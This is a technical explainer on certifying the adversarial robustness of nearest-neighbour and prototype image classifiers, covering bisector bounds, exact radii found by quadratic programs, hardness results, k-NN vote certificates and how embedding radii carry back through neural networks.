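The bisector bound is sometimes already the exact radius, and Voráček and Hein give a simple check for this. The check uses the pair that sets the bound and the point on its bisector closest to the input in the threat norm. If no same-label point is closer to that bisector point than b, the pair's point with the other label, then a change the size of the bound reaches the decision boundary.

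In the small example, the check succeeds for the l1 attacker. At (1.875, 0), A1 and B1 are both 2.125 away and A2 is 2.183 away, so the exact l1 radius is 1.875. The check fails for the l2 attacker because the closest point on the bisector is 2.278 from A1 and B1 but only 1.736 from A2, so the classifier still predicts A there. The exact l2 radius is therefore above 1.819 and at most 1.875, and finding it requires a quadratic program that includes all the same-label points.

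Voráček and Hein report that, for their MNIST classifier, this check determines the exact radius for 43.8% of correctly classified images under l1, 32.6% under l2 and 21.3% under l-infinity. For the CIFAR-10 classifier trained by Saralajew and colleagues, the share is between 72% and 76% in all three norms.

### Classifiers that use other distances

For other distances, the points equally far from a and b generally do not form a flat surface, so the formula no longer applies. We can still define, for each pair, the size of the smallest change that makes the input at least as close to b as to a, and combine these values in the same order as before. Voráček and Hein also prove that the resulting radius is at least the half-gap whenever the classifier's distance and the attacker's change use the same norm.

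Both norms affect how hard it is to find the answer for one pair. In the table, d is the number of coordinates, and "linear" means the time grows in proportion to d.

| Classifier's distance | l1 attacker | l2 attacker | l-infinity attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | NP-hard | NP-hard | d log d |
| l2 | linear | linear | linear |
| l-infinity | linear | d log d | linear |

These results assume that coordinates can take any value. No one knows an algorithm that solves every case of an NP-hard problem in time polynomial in the problem's size, and most computer scientists believe there is none.

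The two hard cases arise because, under l1 distance, an attacker may have to move a coordinate some way without gain before moving it further helps. Suppose a coordinate of the input is 0, and the same coordinate is 5 in a and 6 in b. Moving it from 0 to 5 brings the input closer to both points equally, so the attacker gains nothing. Moving it from 5 to 6 takes the input away from a and towards b, which changes the difference between the two distances by two units in the attacker's favour. If the two values are exchanged, the first five units still gain nothing, and moving past 5 makes things worse for the attacker. The attacker must therefore choose which coordinates are worth moving far enough to gain anything. This resembles the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable set of items within a weight limit, and Voráček and Hein prove hardness by turning knapsack problems into pairs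 of prototypes.

An l-infinity attacker doesn't face this choice because changing one coordinate does not use up the allowance for another. The attacker can move every coordinate towards b until it reaches b's value or has moved the full allowance. This move is best against every same-label point at once, so the combined bound is exact for an l1 classifier and an l-infinity attacker.

The hard cases can still be certified. For an l1 classifier and an l1 attacker, the half-gap is a valid radius and takes almost no computation. For an l2 attacker against the same classifier, dividing the half-gap by the square root of d gives a valid but usually weak radius.

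### Restricting the attacker to valid images

The smallest change that reaches a bisector may produce an input that cannot exist. Pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, so an attacker can't make a black pixel any darker. Excluding impossible images can increase the radius but never reduce it.

For a two-pixel image (0, 0.1) with an A prototype at (0.4, 0.4) and a B prototype at (0.1, 0.8), the distances are 0.5 and 0.707, so the half-gap is 0.104. The prototypes are 0.5 apart, which gives a bisector distance of 0.25. The shortest change that reaches the bisector is (−0.15, 0.2), but the first pixel is already black and cannot go below 0. The attacker must instead brighten the second pixel alone by 0.3125, so the certified radius rises to that value.

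In larger images, the best strategy depends on the threat norm:

- An l2 attacker moves in the direction from a to b, and any pixel that reaches 0 or 1 stays there while the others continue.
- An l1 attacker changes the pixel with the greatest effect until it reaches its limit, and then moves on to the next.
- An l-infinity attacker changes all pixels by the same amount, except those that reach a limit first.

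Sorting the pixels by when they reach their limits, or by their effect in the l1 case, gives the answer in time proportional to d log d. Voráček and Hein avoid most of this work by first using the simple formula to compute a bound for each point with a different label. Pixel limits can only increase this simple bound, so they can skip any point whose simple bound is at least the smallest pixel-limited bound found so far.

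The larger radius holds only for images whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so the guarantee may fail if a system passes values outside that range to the classifier unchanged. Clipping those values to 0 or 1 first restores the guarantee, because clipping never moves a pixel further from its original valid value.

Other restrictions on the input can help in the same way. LPIPS, the measure of visual similarity introduced earlier, is a Euclidean distance between embeddings whose feature blocks each have a fixed length and no negative entries. Voráček and Hein use both facts to certify much larger LPIPS radii for CIFAR-10 images. The embeddings of real images satisfy further restrictions that are too complicated to include, but the certificates remain valid without them because leaving them out only gives the attacker more options.

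### How close the bounds come in practice

Voráček and Hein compare the bounds on the MNIST test set, using their Euclidean classifier with 4,000 prototypes and an l2 attacker.

| Method | Mean radius |
|---|---|
| Half-gap | 0.39 |
| Bisector bound | 1.86 |
| Bisector bound with pixel limits | 1.96 |
| Exact radius | 1.99 |

Replacing the half-gap with the bisector bound removes most of the shortfall relative to the exact radius. Accounting for pixel limits raises the bound by a further 0.10, leaving an average shortfall of 0.03.

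The training of these prototypes favours the bisector bound, but the bound is also close to the exact radius for plain 1-NN, which has no such training. On 100 correctly classified MNIST images, Wang and colleagues found a mean bisector bound of 1.370 and a mean exact radius of 1.491. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, the means were 1.073 and 1.128. The mean bound was therefore 92% and 95% of the mean exact radius without using pixel limits, although 100 images is a small sample.

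Using the dual norm gives much larger bounds against l1 and l-infinity attackers. With pixel limits, the same prototype classifier has a mean bound of 11.77 in l1 and 0.16 in l-infinity, while converting the l2 mean of 1.96 would give only 1.96 and 0.07.

For the classifier that uses l-infinity distance, by contrast, the best bound against an l-infinity attacker exceeds the half-gap by only 0.007 on average. Most of that comes from the pixel limits, since the pair bound without them exceeds the half-gap by 0.0015.

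Voráček and Hein bounded the radii for the whole MNIST test set in 33 seconds for l2, 131 for l-infinity and 188 for l1, about a hundredth of the time needed for exact radii. A quicker version of the l2 calculation took under two seconds and certified 67% of the images at radius 1.58, compared with 73% for exact radii.

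## Solving for the exact radius

In the small example, the bisector bound leaves the exact l2 radius between 1.819 and 1.875. The bound is lower than the exact radius because it handles the same-label points one at a time, whereas a single change must bring the input at least as close to B1 as to either A1 or A2. The shortest change that reaches the bisector of A1 and B1 leaves the input closer to A2 than to B1. The shortest change that reaches the bisector of A2 and B1, (1.269, 0.846), leaves it much closer to A1 than to B1.

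The exact radius is the length of the shortest change that satisfies both conditions at once. For a Euclidean classifier, a computer can find this change in a reasonable time.

### One program for each other-label point

Let (x1, x2) be the change to the input. The condition for reaching a bisector, δ·(b − a) ≥ (d_b² − d_a²) / 2, gives one inequality for each A point. With both sides doubled, the attacker's problem for B1 is:

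minimise x1² + x2², subject to
8x1 − 2x2 ≥ 15 (at least as close to B1 as to A1)
6x1 + 4x2 ≥ 11 (at least as close to B1 as to A2)

This is a quadratic program, a problem of minimising a quadratic quantity subject to linear inequalities. The shortest change that meets either constraint alone violates the other, so the solution must meet both with equality. Solving the two resulting equations gives x1 = 41/22 and x2 = −1/22, or about (1.864, −0.045), with length 1.864. A1, A2 and B1 are all 2.137 from that point.

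In general, the program for an other-label point b has one constraint for every same-label point. It omits the remaining other-label points because if one of them is closer than b, the input has still lost its label. The exact radius is the smallest solution over all choices of b. B2 has a bisector distance of 2.5, so its program cannot give a solution below 1.864 and we can skip it. The exact l2 radius of the input is therefore 1.864.

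The attack that moves straight towards B1 succeeds at 1.875, so it overestimates the radius by less than 1%. The overestimate is much larger on images. For 100 MNIST images under 1-NN, Wang and colleagues found that an attack moving straight towards a nearby image with another label gave a mean radius of 1.851, about 24% above the exact mean of 1.491.

The quadratic program makes exact solving feasible because it avoids listing every place where the faces of a Voronoi cell meet. A reference point's Voronoi cell is the region of inputs closest to that point, and its faces lie on bisectors. The nearest point of a cell may lie on one face or where many faces meet, and the number of such intersections can grow exponentially with the number of coordinates. Wang and colleagues cite a method for computing all the cells whose time grows as n^(d/2) for n points in an even number d of dimensions, which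 is n^392 for MNIST. In the quadratic program, each constraint restricts the changed input to one side of a hyperplane, so the allowed region is convex, and algorithms can solve convex quadratic programs in polynomial time. By contrast, finding the exact radius is NP-hard for neural networks with the common ReLU activation and for ensembles of decision trees.

### Linear programs for the other threat norms

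Changing the threat norm changes only the quantity to minimise. For an l-infinity attacker, the program minimises a single number v, with extra constraints that keep every coordinate of the change between −v and v. For an l1 attacker, each coordinate of the change has its own limit, and the program minimises the sum of these limits. Both are linear programs, in which the objective and the constraints are linear. Pixel limits add linear constraints but don't change the type of any of these programs.

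For B1 and an l-infinity attacker, the solution is again (41/22, −1/22), with size 1.8636. The bisector bound for this attacker was 1.5, about a fifth below the exact radius. For an l1 attacker, the bound was already exact at 1.875.

### Certificates before the solver finishes

Without solving the program, we can prove a lower bound on the l2 radius for B1 that is within 0.001 of the exact value. Adding twice the first constraint to the second gives 22x1 ≥ 41, so any change that satisfies both must move the first coordinate by at least 1.8636. The change's l2 length is therefore at least 1.8636.

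The same argument works with any non-negative weights. (A negative weight would reverse its inequality.) Give each same-label point a a weight λ_a, and let c_a = (d_b² − d_a²) / 2 be the right-hand side of its original constraint. Adding the weighted constraints gives

δ·u ≥ Σ λ_a c_a, where u = Σ λ_a (b − a)

The dot product δ·u is at most the size of δ times the dual norm of u. So, as long as u is not zero, every change that makes b at least as close as all the same-label points has size at least

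(Σ λ_a c_a) / (dual norm of u)

Putting all the weight on one same-label point gives that point's bisector distance. Weights of 2 on A1 and 1 on A2 give u = (11, 0) and a weighted sum of 20.5. The dual norms of u for l1, l2 and l-infinity attackers are all 11, so these weights certify a radius of 20.5 / 11 = 1.8636 against B1 in all three cases.

The original program is called the primal problem, and choosing the best weights is called the dual problem. For l2, Wang and colleagues write the dual as maximising Σ λ_a c_a − ½‖u‖². Any non-negative weights give a certificate, and the best weights give the exact radius against b. In the example, the best weights are about 0.351 and 0.153. They give u = (1.864, −0.045), which is the smallest successful change.

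A user who stops the solver early must therefore know whether the returned number comes from the primal or the dual problem. An unfinished dual solution gives a radius that is safe to certify but may be too small. An unfinished primal solution is a change that meets the constraints, so it is a successful attack, but its size may exceed the exact radius. In the example, (1.875, 0) meets both constraints, but certifying an l2 radius of 1.875 would be wrong.

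An attack needs only one primal solution for one other-label point, while a certificate needs a lower bound for every other-label point. Most of these bounds can be plain bisector distances. In the example, the lower bounds of 1.8636 for B1 and 2.5 for B2 together certify a radius of 1.8636 for the input.

### How the solver finds the weights

Wang and colleagues solve the dual by changing one weight at a time:

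```
function dual_radius(x, b, same_label_points):
    for each same-label point a_i:
        v_i = b - a_i
        c_i = (||x - b||^2 - ||x - a_i||^2) / 2
        weight_i = 0
    u = 0; best = 0
    repeat until no weight changes noticeably:
        for each i: g_i = c_i - dot(v_i, u)
        choose the i for which max(weight_i + g_i, 0)
            differs most from weight_i
        weight_i = max(weight_i + g_i / ||v_i||^2, 0)
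        u = sum of weight_i * v_i
        best = max(best, (sum of weight_i * c_i) / ||u||)
    return best
```

Here g_i is the amount by which the current change u falls short of constraint i. A large positive g_i means u has not brought the input close enough to b relative to a_i, so the weight of a_i goes up. The code assumes that b does not coincide with any same-label point.

For B1, the first four updates certify radii of 1.819, 1.853, 1.855 and 1.862. If the application only needs protection against changes of up to 1.85, the solver can stop after the second update.

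This method suits the problem because very few weights end up above zero. A positive weight means that, at the solution, the same-label point is exactly as far from the changed input as b is. In 100 programs from MNIST, Wang and colleagues found an average of 50 positive weights among about 7,600. Before starting, they also discard same-label points that are too far from the input for any change of the relevant size to make them closer than b. The constraints for these points hold automatically, so their weights are zero.

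A commercial solver took 20 seconds to solve a single program when the training set had 6,000 images. Wang and colleagues report that their method handles all the programs for one input in 3 seconds, partly because it avoids solving most of them.

### Skipping most of the programs

An MNIST image has about 54,000 training images with other labels, and each has its own program. Only the smallest solution matters, so a cheap lower bound can rule out most of the others. Voráček and Hein organise the calculation as follows:

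1. Find the closest same-label point a*, and compute the bisector distance between a* and each other-label point, measured in the threat norm.
2. Take the smallest of these distances as a first certified radius, and let b* be the other-label point that gives it.
3. Check whether this radius is already exact, using the closest point on the bisector of a* and b*. If it is, the calculation ends.
4. Otherwise, solve the program for b*. Its solution is a successful attack, and its size μ is an upper bound on the exact radius.
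5. Go through the remaining other-label points. Skip any point whose bisector distance is at least μ, and solve the program for any other. Whenever a solution is smaller than μ, replace μ with its size.
6. Return μ.

Skipping is safe because the solution of a program is never smaller than the bisector distance for the same other-label point. In the small example, step 2 gives 1.819 with B1, step 3 fails because of A2, and step 4 gives 1.864. Step 5 skips B2 because its distance of 2.5 exceeds 1.864, so only one program has to be solved.

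The dual also saves time within step 5. As the solver improves the weights for an other-label point, the certified distance to it rises. Once that distance reaches μ, the point cannot determine the exact radius, so the solver can move on without finishing the program.

The order of the points matters because an early small value of μ rules out more of the others. Wang and colleagues start with the other-label point closest to the input and solve 2.53 programs per MNIST image on average. Without sorting, the average is 25.49, and the mean time rises from 8.3 to 36.7 seconds. Starting with the closest points also finds very good attacks early. After at most ten programs, the mean size of the best attack was 1.491, equal to the exact mean to three decimals, so the rest of the work mainly proves that no smaller attack exists.

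### The cost per image

Learned prototypes reduce the computation further because there are fewer points to check. Voráček and Hein measured exact certification for their 4,000-prototype MNIST classifier and for the 1,280-prototype CIFAR-10 classifier of Saralajew and colleagues.

| Images | Threat norm | Programs per image | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | l1 | 1.86 | 0.54 |
| MNIST | l2 | 1.77 | 0.49 |
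| MNIST | l-infinity | 2.75 | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | l1 | 1.54 | 0.76 |
| CIFAR-10 | l2 | 1.35 | 0.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity | 1.43 | 0.9 |

Without pruning, each image would need 3,600 programs on MNIST and 1,152 on CIFAR-10. The l2 totals imply that the program counts are averages over only the images that the check in step 3 does not settle. Averaged over all correctly classified MNIST images, the l2 count is about 1.2 programs per image.

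These running times are short enough for evaluating a test set, but probably too long for a system that has to certify thousands of inputs a second. They also apply only to classifiers that use a single nearest neighbour. Sitawarin, Kornaropoulos and colleagues point out in *Adversarial Examples for k-Nearest Neighbor Classifiers Based on Higher-Order Voronoi Diagrams* that with k neighbours, the number of programs can grow with the number of possible groups of k reference points.

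### How much exact solving can change the result

The clearest gain is for an MNIST classifier with 256 prototypes per digit, which Saralajew and colleagues trained in 2020. It labels 95.8% of unaltered test images correctly. Voráček and Hein raised its certified robust accuracy at an l2 radius of 1.58 from 34.4% to 67.1% by replacing the half-gap with exact radii.

Voráček and Hein list five neural networks with deterministic certificates, whose certified robust accuracies at this radius range from 44.5% to 62.8%. Compared with these networks, the prototype classifier ranks last with the half-gap but first with exact radii. The comparison is still somewhat unfair to the networks, because their figures are only lower bounds. Known attacks reduce the best network's accuracy only to 81.9%, so its true robust accuracy is between 62.8% and 81.9% and could well be higher than the prototype classifier's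 67.1%.

The quick bisector calculation came close to exact solving on Voráček and Hein's own MNIST classifier, so most of the improvement for the 2020 classifier probably comes from replacing the half-gap with any bound that uses the bisector, rather than from solving a quadratic program. The improvement was small for the 2020 CIFAR-10 classifier at radius 36/255, where exact solving raised the certified share from 38.1% to 41.5%.

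An exact radius also depends on which inputs the attacker may use. Wang and colleagues computed an error of 27.06% for 1-NN on MNIST under l-infinity changes of up to 0.1. Their certificate and attack give the same figure, so it is exact for an attacker who can ignore the limits on pixel brightness. Voráček and Hein respect those limits and certify 78.3% of images at the same radius, so the error is at most 21.7%. The two evaluations start from slightly different accuracies, but most of the difference in error probably comes from the pixel limits. A lower bound on the radius that respects these limits can therefore be larger than an exact radius that ignores them.

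### Pairings that are too hard to solve

Everything so far assumes that the classifier uses Euclidean distance. Voráček and Hein also determine how hard the full problem is for other distances when coordinates must lie between 0 and 1:

| Classifier's distance | l1 attacker | l2 attacker | l-infinity attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | NP-hard | NP-hard | polynomial |
| l2 | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
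| l-infinity | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |

The l1 row follows from two earlier results. Solving even a single pair is NP-hard against an l1 or l2 attacker, and the combined pair bound is exact against an l-infinity attacker.

The difficulty of the l-infinity classifier is more surprising, since each of its pairs is easy to solve and only combining them is hard. Under l-infinity distance, a same-label point is far away if it differs greatly in just one coordinate. The attacker can choose a different coordinate for each same-label point, but a value that helps against one point may hurt against another.

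Voráček and Hein prove that these choices can be as hard as 3-SAT, which is NP-hard. The task in 3-SAT is to decide whether variables can be set to true or false so that every clause in a list holds. A clause might be "p is true, or q is false, or r is true". They turn each variable into a coordinate, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and add one extra coordinate. The only point with the other label has 3 in the extra coordinate and 0 elsewhere, so every valid input is at least 2 away from it.

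Each clause becomes a same-label point. Its coordinate is −1 for a variable that appears unnegated in the clause, 2 for one that appears negated, and 0 for everything else. A valid input is at most 2 away from this point, and exactly 2 away only when it satisfies the clause. For example, if p appears unnegated, the point's coordinate for p is −1, so the input's coordinate for p must be 1 to be 2 away. An input can therefore be as close to the other-label point as to every same-label point only if it satisfies every clause. Even deciding whether any valid input can tie, without finding the smallest change, is thus as hard as solving 3-SAT.

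This is a worst-case result, and many individual inputs may still be easy. For an l-infinity classifier, the check in step 3 remains valid, so the pair bound is sometimes the exact radius. When the check fails, one can still report an interval from a pair bound to the size of the best attack found. For an l1 classifier facing an l1 or l2 attacker, the lower end can be the half-gap, converted to the attacker's norm if necessary.

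The interval can be very narrow. Saralajew and colleagues trained an l-infinity classifier on MNIST and placed its robust accuracy at radius 0.3 between 79.42% and 83.61%. Voráček and Hein narrowed this to between 80.76% and 81.04%. About two-thirds of the narrowing came from a stronger attack rather than a better proof. They lowered the upper end by running AutoAttack with the negative distance to each label's closest prototype as that label's score.

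Euclidean distance guarantees that the exact radius is computable, but it may produce a less robust classifier. At an l-infinity radius of 0.1 on MNIST, Voráček and Hein's Euclidean classifier has an exact robust accuracy of 85.8%, while their l-infinity classifier has a certified robust accuracy of 91.19%. However, the l-infinity classifier's exact radii are NP-hard to compute in general, and it labels fewer unaltered images correctly (94.69% against 97.3%). It is still the better choice for someone who mainly cares about l-infinity attacks of that size.

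## Certifying a vote among several neighbours

A single mislabelled example can greatly reduce the certified radius of a 1-NN classifier. Adding a B point at (0, −1.2) to the small example cut the exact radius to 0.1, because that point is almost as close to the input as A1. In a vote among three neighbours, the added point supplies only one of the two votes B needs to win, and the next closest B point is 4 away. The prediction A then has a certified radius of 0.882.

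The 1-NN radius can also be too large for a vote. For example, suppose the input is at 0 on a line, with A points at −1 and −4.9 and B points at 5 and 5.1. The closest points of each label give a half-gap of 2. But with k = 3, moving the input just over 0.1 to the right makes both B points closer than the second A point, so B wins by two votes to one.

### The ordered-distance bound

Suppose there are two labels and k = 2m − 1, so that m votes are a majority. In *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*, Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2025) imagine a ball growing around the input. The label whose m-th point enters the ball first wins the vote.

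Let s_m be the m-th smallest distance to a point with the predicted label, and t_m the m-th smallest distance to a point with the other label. Then

certified radius = (t_m − s_m) / 2

This formula follows from the triangle inequality and is not taken from the literature. The proof is very similar to the half-gap proof. Let e be the size of the change to the input.

1. At least m points with the predicted label were within s_m of the input. They are now within s_m + e.
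2. At most m − 1 points with the other label were closer than t_m. All the rest are still at least t_m − e away.
3. If e is smaller than (t_m − s_m) / 2, a ball of radius s_m + e around the changed input contains at least m points with the predicted label and at most m − 1 with the other. The predicted label wins.

For k = 3 in the original four-point example, m is 2 and the radius is (5.099 − 2.236) / 2 = 1.431. For k = 1, the formula gives the ordinary half-gap.

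The neighbours may change within this radius. A radius of half the gap between the k-th and (k+1)-st distances guarantees the stricter condition that the k neighbours stay the same. In the example, that radius is (5.099 − 4) / 2 = 0.549. Sumiya (2026) proves in *Finite and Dynamic Stability Horizons for Nearest-Neighbor Future Structures* that the neighbours also stay the same if the input and every stored point each move by less than a quarter of this gap. Certifying against attackers who add or delete stored points requires other methods, such as those in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2020).

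### A tighter bound from bisectors

The closest published equivalent, by Wang and colleagues, uses bisector distances. For B to win the vote, m of its points must each be closer to the changed input than all but at most m − 1 of the A points. For each B point, the change must therefore be at least as long as the m-th largest bisector distance between that point and the A points. Since B needs m such points, the bound is the m-th smallest of these values across the B points.

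With k = 3, the second-largest bisector distance is 1.525 for B1 and 1.565 for B2. The certified radius is the second smallest of these values, 1.565. For Euclidean distance and an l2 attacker, this bound is always at least as large as the ordered-distance bound, as in the one-neighbour case.

The exact radius is much larger, about 3.079. B wins only if B1 and B2 are both closer than A1 or both closer than A2, and the shortest change to the input that achieves either is about (−0.214, 3.071), which has that length. The bound is smaller because it handles B1 and B2 separately, whereas they lie on opposite sides of the input, which makes it difficult to approach both.

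Going from one neighbour to three therefore raises the exact radius from 1.864 to 3.079 but lowers the half-gap certificate from 1.5 to 1.431. Someone comparing only the certificates would wrongly conclude that voting makes this prediction slightly less robust.

The same problem may affect real data. Wang and colleagues measured certificates and attacks on 100 correctly classified MNIST images, using only the digits 0 and 8.

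| k | Mean certified radius | Mean size of their best attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.268 | 2.494 |
| 3 | 2.230 | 3.089 |
| 5 | 2.201 | 3.417 |
| 7 | 2.193 | 3.636 |
| 9 | 2.183 | 3.786 |

They call both bounds tight, but at k = 9 the mean change found by the attack is 73% larger than the mean certified radius, and the exact mean could be almost anywhere in between. Part of this gap probably arises because the attack gets weaker as k grows. On images of two kinds of clothing, Sitawarin and colleagues later found changes at k = 7 that were on average 16% smaller than those from Wang and colleagues' attack.

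### Tied votes

With two labels and an odd k, a tie can occur only when two points are exactly the same distance from the input, but with an even k, ties can fill whole regions. Barceló and colleagues give the example of a line where the odd numbers have one label and the even numbers have the other. With k = 2, the vote is tied at every point on the line.

The certificate then depends on the tie-breaking rule. For k = 2 in the small example, the ordered-distance argument gives three different radii:

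| If the two neighbours disagree | Distances to compare | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| The attack counts as successful | Closest B and second-closest A | 0.882 |
| The closer neighbour decides | Closest B and closest A | 1.5 |
| The classifier always returns A | Second-closest B and closest A | 2.050 |

The first row is the safe choice if the classifier breaks ties at random. For k = 2q, its radius is half of t_q − s_(q+1). The second row is the same as 1-NN, because the closer of the two neighbours always decides the vote.

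### More than two labels

The simplest way to handle more than two labels is to treat all labels except the predicted one as a single label. Wang and colleagues note that their bound remains valid when they do this. The ordered-distance bound does too. If the predicted label keeps a majority over all the others combined, none of them can beat it.

Pooling fails when the winner has the most votes but no majority. Suppose k = 5 and the distances are:

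| Label | Distances from the input |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 1.5, 6 |
| B | 2, 7 |
| C | 2.5, 7.5 |
| D | 3, 9 |

A wins with two votes, against one each for B, C and D. The pooled bound compares A's third distance, 6, with the third distance among all the other points, 3. Since 3 − 6 is negative, the bound certifies nothing. Requiring the five nearest neighbours to stay the same does give a certificate, with radius (6 − 3) / 2 = 1.5.

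Counting the votes each label could receive does better. The following test checks whether a change of size e can alter the result:

```
function vote_is_safe(e, distances, labels, k, winner):
    # equal distances are resolved against the winner
    sure = winner's votes among the k closest points, after
           adding e to its distances and subtracting e from all others
    for each other label c:
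        possible = c's votes among the k closest points, after
                   subtracting e from its distances and adding e to all others
        if possible >= sure: return false
    return true
```

In the example, A is guaranteed two votes for any e below 2.75. B can gain a second vote only when e reaches 2, because its point at distance 7 can then be as close as D's point at distance 3. C and D need larger changes, so the certified radius is 2. A binary search over e finds this radius, since a vote certified at one value of e is also certified at every smaller value.

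This test is also a derivation, not a published method. It is still conservative because it lets the attacker use separate worst cases for A's votes and for each rival's votes.

### Distance-weighted votes

Many programs give closer neighbours more weight, often 1 divided by the distance, and this can make the ordered-distance bound false. For example, if the input is at 0 on a line, with two A points at −2 and B points at 1.2 and 10, then with k = 3 and these weights A wins by a total of 1 to 0.833. The ordered-distance formula gives a radius of (10 − 2) / 2 = 4, but moving the input just over 0.133 to the right gives B the larger total, because the weights change even though the three nearest neighbours stay the same.

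The vote-counting test also works with sums of weights in place of vote counts, provided that each weight is nonnegative, depends only on its own point's distance, and does not increase with that distance. In the small example with k = 4, a plain vote is a tie, but a vote weighted by inverse distance predicts A, with a certified radius of about 1.478. This extension, too, follows from the distance bounds and does not come from a published source.

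### Searching for the exact radius

An order-k Voronoi cell is the region of inputs that have the same k closest reference points. The result of an unweighted vote cannot change inside a cell, so the exact radius is the distance to the nearest cell with a different result. In the small example with k = 3, each cell leaves out one of the four points. A wins if that point belongs to B, and B wins otherwise.

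With 60,000 training images and k = 3, there are about 36 trillion groups of three. Many of their cells are empty, but solving a quadratic program for every group is still infeasible.

Barceló and colleagues prove that, for Euclidean distance, an exact search takes polynomial time for any fixed k, but the degree of the polynomial grows with k. They also show that no algorithm can avoid this kind of growth if widely believed assumptions in complexity theory hold. Better software may therefore help with many inputs, but it probably can't make the worst cases fast when k is large.

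GeoAdEx, the algorithm by Sitawarin and colleagues, avoids examining distant cells by searching outwards from the input:

1. Find the cell that contains the input, and put its faces in a queue ordered by their distance from the input.
2. Remove the closest face from the queue and look at the cell on its other side.
3. If that cell has a different result, stop. The distance to the face is the exact radius.
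4. Otherwise, add the new cell's faces to the queue and return to step 2, skipping cells already visited.

Crossing a face replaces one of the k neighbours with another point. Because the search processes faces in order of distance, it cannot miss a closer label change. If it stops early, the distance to the last face processed is a certified radius, and the distance to the best attack found is an upper bound on the true radius.

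These guarantees require the algorithm to find every face of every cell it visits. With n stored points, this can require testing k(n − k) bisectors for a cell defined by k neighbours. To save time, the version used for larger k checks only a limited number of stored points near each neighbour, 20 in the main experiments, so it may miss a face that leads to a closer change of label.

The approximate version therefore gives only an upper bound on the exact radius, and the distance to the last face removed is no longer a certificate. Sitawarin and colleagues still check any face that leads to a different label against all the bisectors, so the attacks the approximate version returns do succeed.

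They compared this version of GeoAdEx with three earlier attacks on seven datasets, using 100 test inputs from each and a limit of 100 seconds per input. GeoAdEx found the smallest mean change on all seven datasets for k = 3 and k = 5, and on four for k = 7. On average, its changes were 11%, 8% and 4% smaller than the best competitor's for k = 3, 5 and 7. The largest improvement was just over 25%, on a diabetes dataset with k = 3, where the mean change fell from 0.1055 to 0.0786.

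The search was slow, taking between 12 and 107 minutes per 100 inputs for k = 3, while the attack by Wang and colleagues took between 2 and 6. The published running times are identical for k = 3, 5 and 7, presumably through a copying error, so we can't learn much from them about how running time grows with k.

### Bounding the distances over a whole region

If the application only requires protection against changes of a fixed size, a program can avoid searching through the cells. Abstract interpretation is a technique from program analysis that runs a calculation on sets of values instead of single values. Fassina, Ranzato and Zanella (2024), in *Robustness verification of k-nearest neighbors by abstract interpretation*, apply it as follows:

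1. Describe the allowed inputs by a range for each coordinate.
2. Compute the smallest and largest possible distance from these inputs to each stored point.
3. Use these distance ranges to bound the number of votes each label can receive.
4. List the labels that can still win. If there is only one, the prediction is certified.

The program can tighten the vote ranges because the votes must add up to k. Suppose k = 7, one label has between 2 and 4 votes, and the only other label has between 1 and 3. The first must have exactly 4 and the second exactly 3, so the first wins.

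Distance ranges suit an l-infinity attacker, whose allowed changes form a box. In the small example with k = 3, computing distance ranges over a square and applying the ordered-distance argument certifies an l-infinity radius of 1.165. At that radius, A2 is at most 3.835 away and B2 is at least 3.835 away from every point in the square. Converting the l2 radius of 1.431 to an l-infinity radius gives only 1.012.

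Computing a separate range for each distance loses information about the input's position. Suppose the stored points are at 2 and 3 on a line, and the input can be anywhere from −1 to 1. The point at 2 is always closer, but the distance ranges are 1 to 3 and 2 to 4. These ranges overlap, so a program that compares only the ranges can't prove which point is closer.

Fassina and colleagues also use zonotopes, which record how several quantities depend on the same change. Zonotopes solve this example, but because they approximate squared distances, they fail to certify some inputs that simple ranges can. It is safe to run both methods and accept a certificate from either.

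The tool NAVe was tested on seven datasets common in robustness research and two more for fairness. On several datasets, with k = 1, 3, 5 and 7, it certified more than 90% of test inputs as correct and stable for changes of up to ±2%. The results are encouraging, though 2% is a small change.

Ranzato, Shakeel and Zanella (2025), in *Exact Robustness Certification of k-Nearest Neighbors*, remove the remaining imprecision. Their method divides the space into hypercubes and builds a graph of which stored points can be closer to the input than others within the allowed region. It certifies every prediction that is stable throughout a region of the chosen size, and they report significantly higher certification rates than earlier methods. Repeating the test with regions of different sizes can bracket the exact radius as narrowly as needed, but each size requires another run.

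## Carrying the radius back through a neural network

When a classifier compares embeddings from a neural network, the radii described so far are distances an embedding can move without changing the prediction. But an attacker changes the pixels, and a small change there can move the embedding a long way.

If a network multiplies its input by 1,000, an embedding radius of 1.5 corresponds to an input radius of 0.0015. Another network might multiply its input by a million, so an embedding radius guarantees no particular input radius without a limit on the network's sensitivity.

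### A classifier that is robust only in its own distance

LPIPS, the measure of visual similarity, compares embeddings from a fixed network, AlexNet. Voráček and Hein trained prototypes in this embedding space to classify CIFAR-10 photographs. Their classifier labels 80.3% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 48.6% for the classifier of Saralajew and colleagues, which compares images with prototypes pixel by pixel. Its certified robust accuracy against changes measured in LPIPS is 40.5%, and an attack designed for that distance reduced its accuracy only to 70.3%.

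Attacks limited by the size of the pixel changes were much more successful:

| l-infinity change | Accuracy under attack | l2 change | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 49% | 0.14 | 51% |
| 2/255 | 23% | 0.25 | 29% |
| 4/255 | 2% | 0.5 | 5% |
| 8/255 | 0% | 1 | 0% |

The certificate covers only changes that are small in LPIPS, so these results do not contradict it. A change of 8/255 per pixel is hard for a person to see, but it can evidently move AlexNet's embedding further than the certificate allows.

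Robustness to LPIPS attacks may not be a good sign of robustness to l2 or l-infinity attacks. A neural network that Laidlaw and colleagues trained against LPIPS attacks kept only 9.8% accuracy under them, but Voráček and Hein report that it resists l2 and l-infinity attacks better than their own classifier does.

### The composition rule

A Lipschitz constant for the network converts a certified radius in the embedding space into one in the input space. Suppose the network has Lipschitz constant L, and r is a certified radius for the decision at the embedding of x.

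1. An attacker replaces x with an input at distance e from it.
2. The embedding moves by at most L × e.
3. If e is smaller than r / L, the embedding moves by less than r, so the label does not change.

The certified radius for the input is therefore r / L. With the half-gap as the embedding radius, this becomes

certified radius = distance gap between embeddings / (2L)

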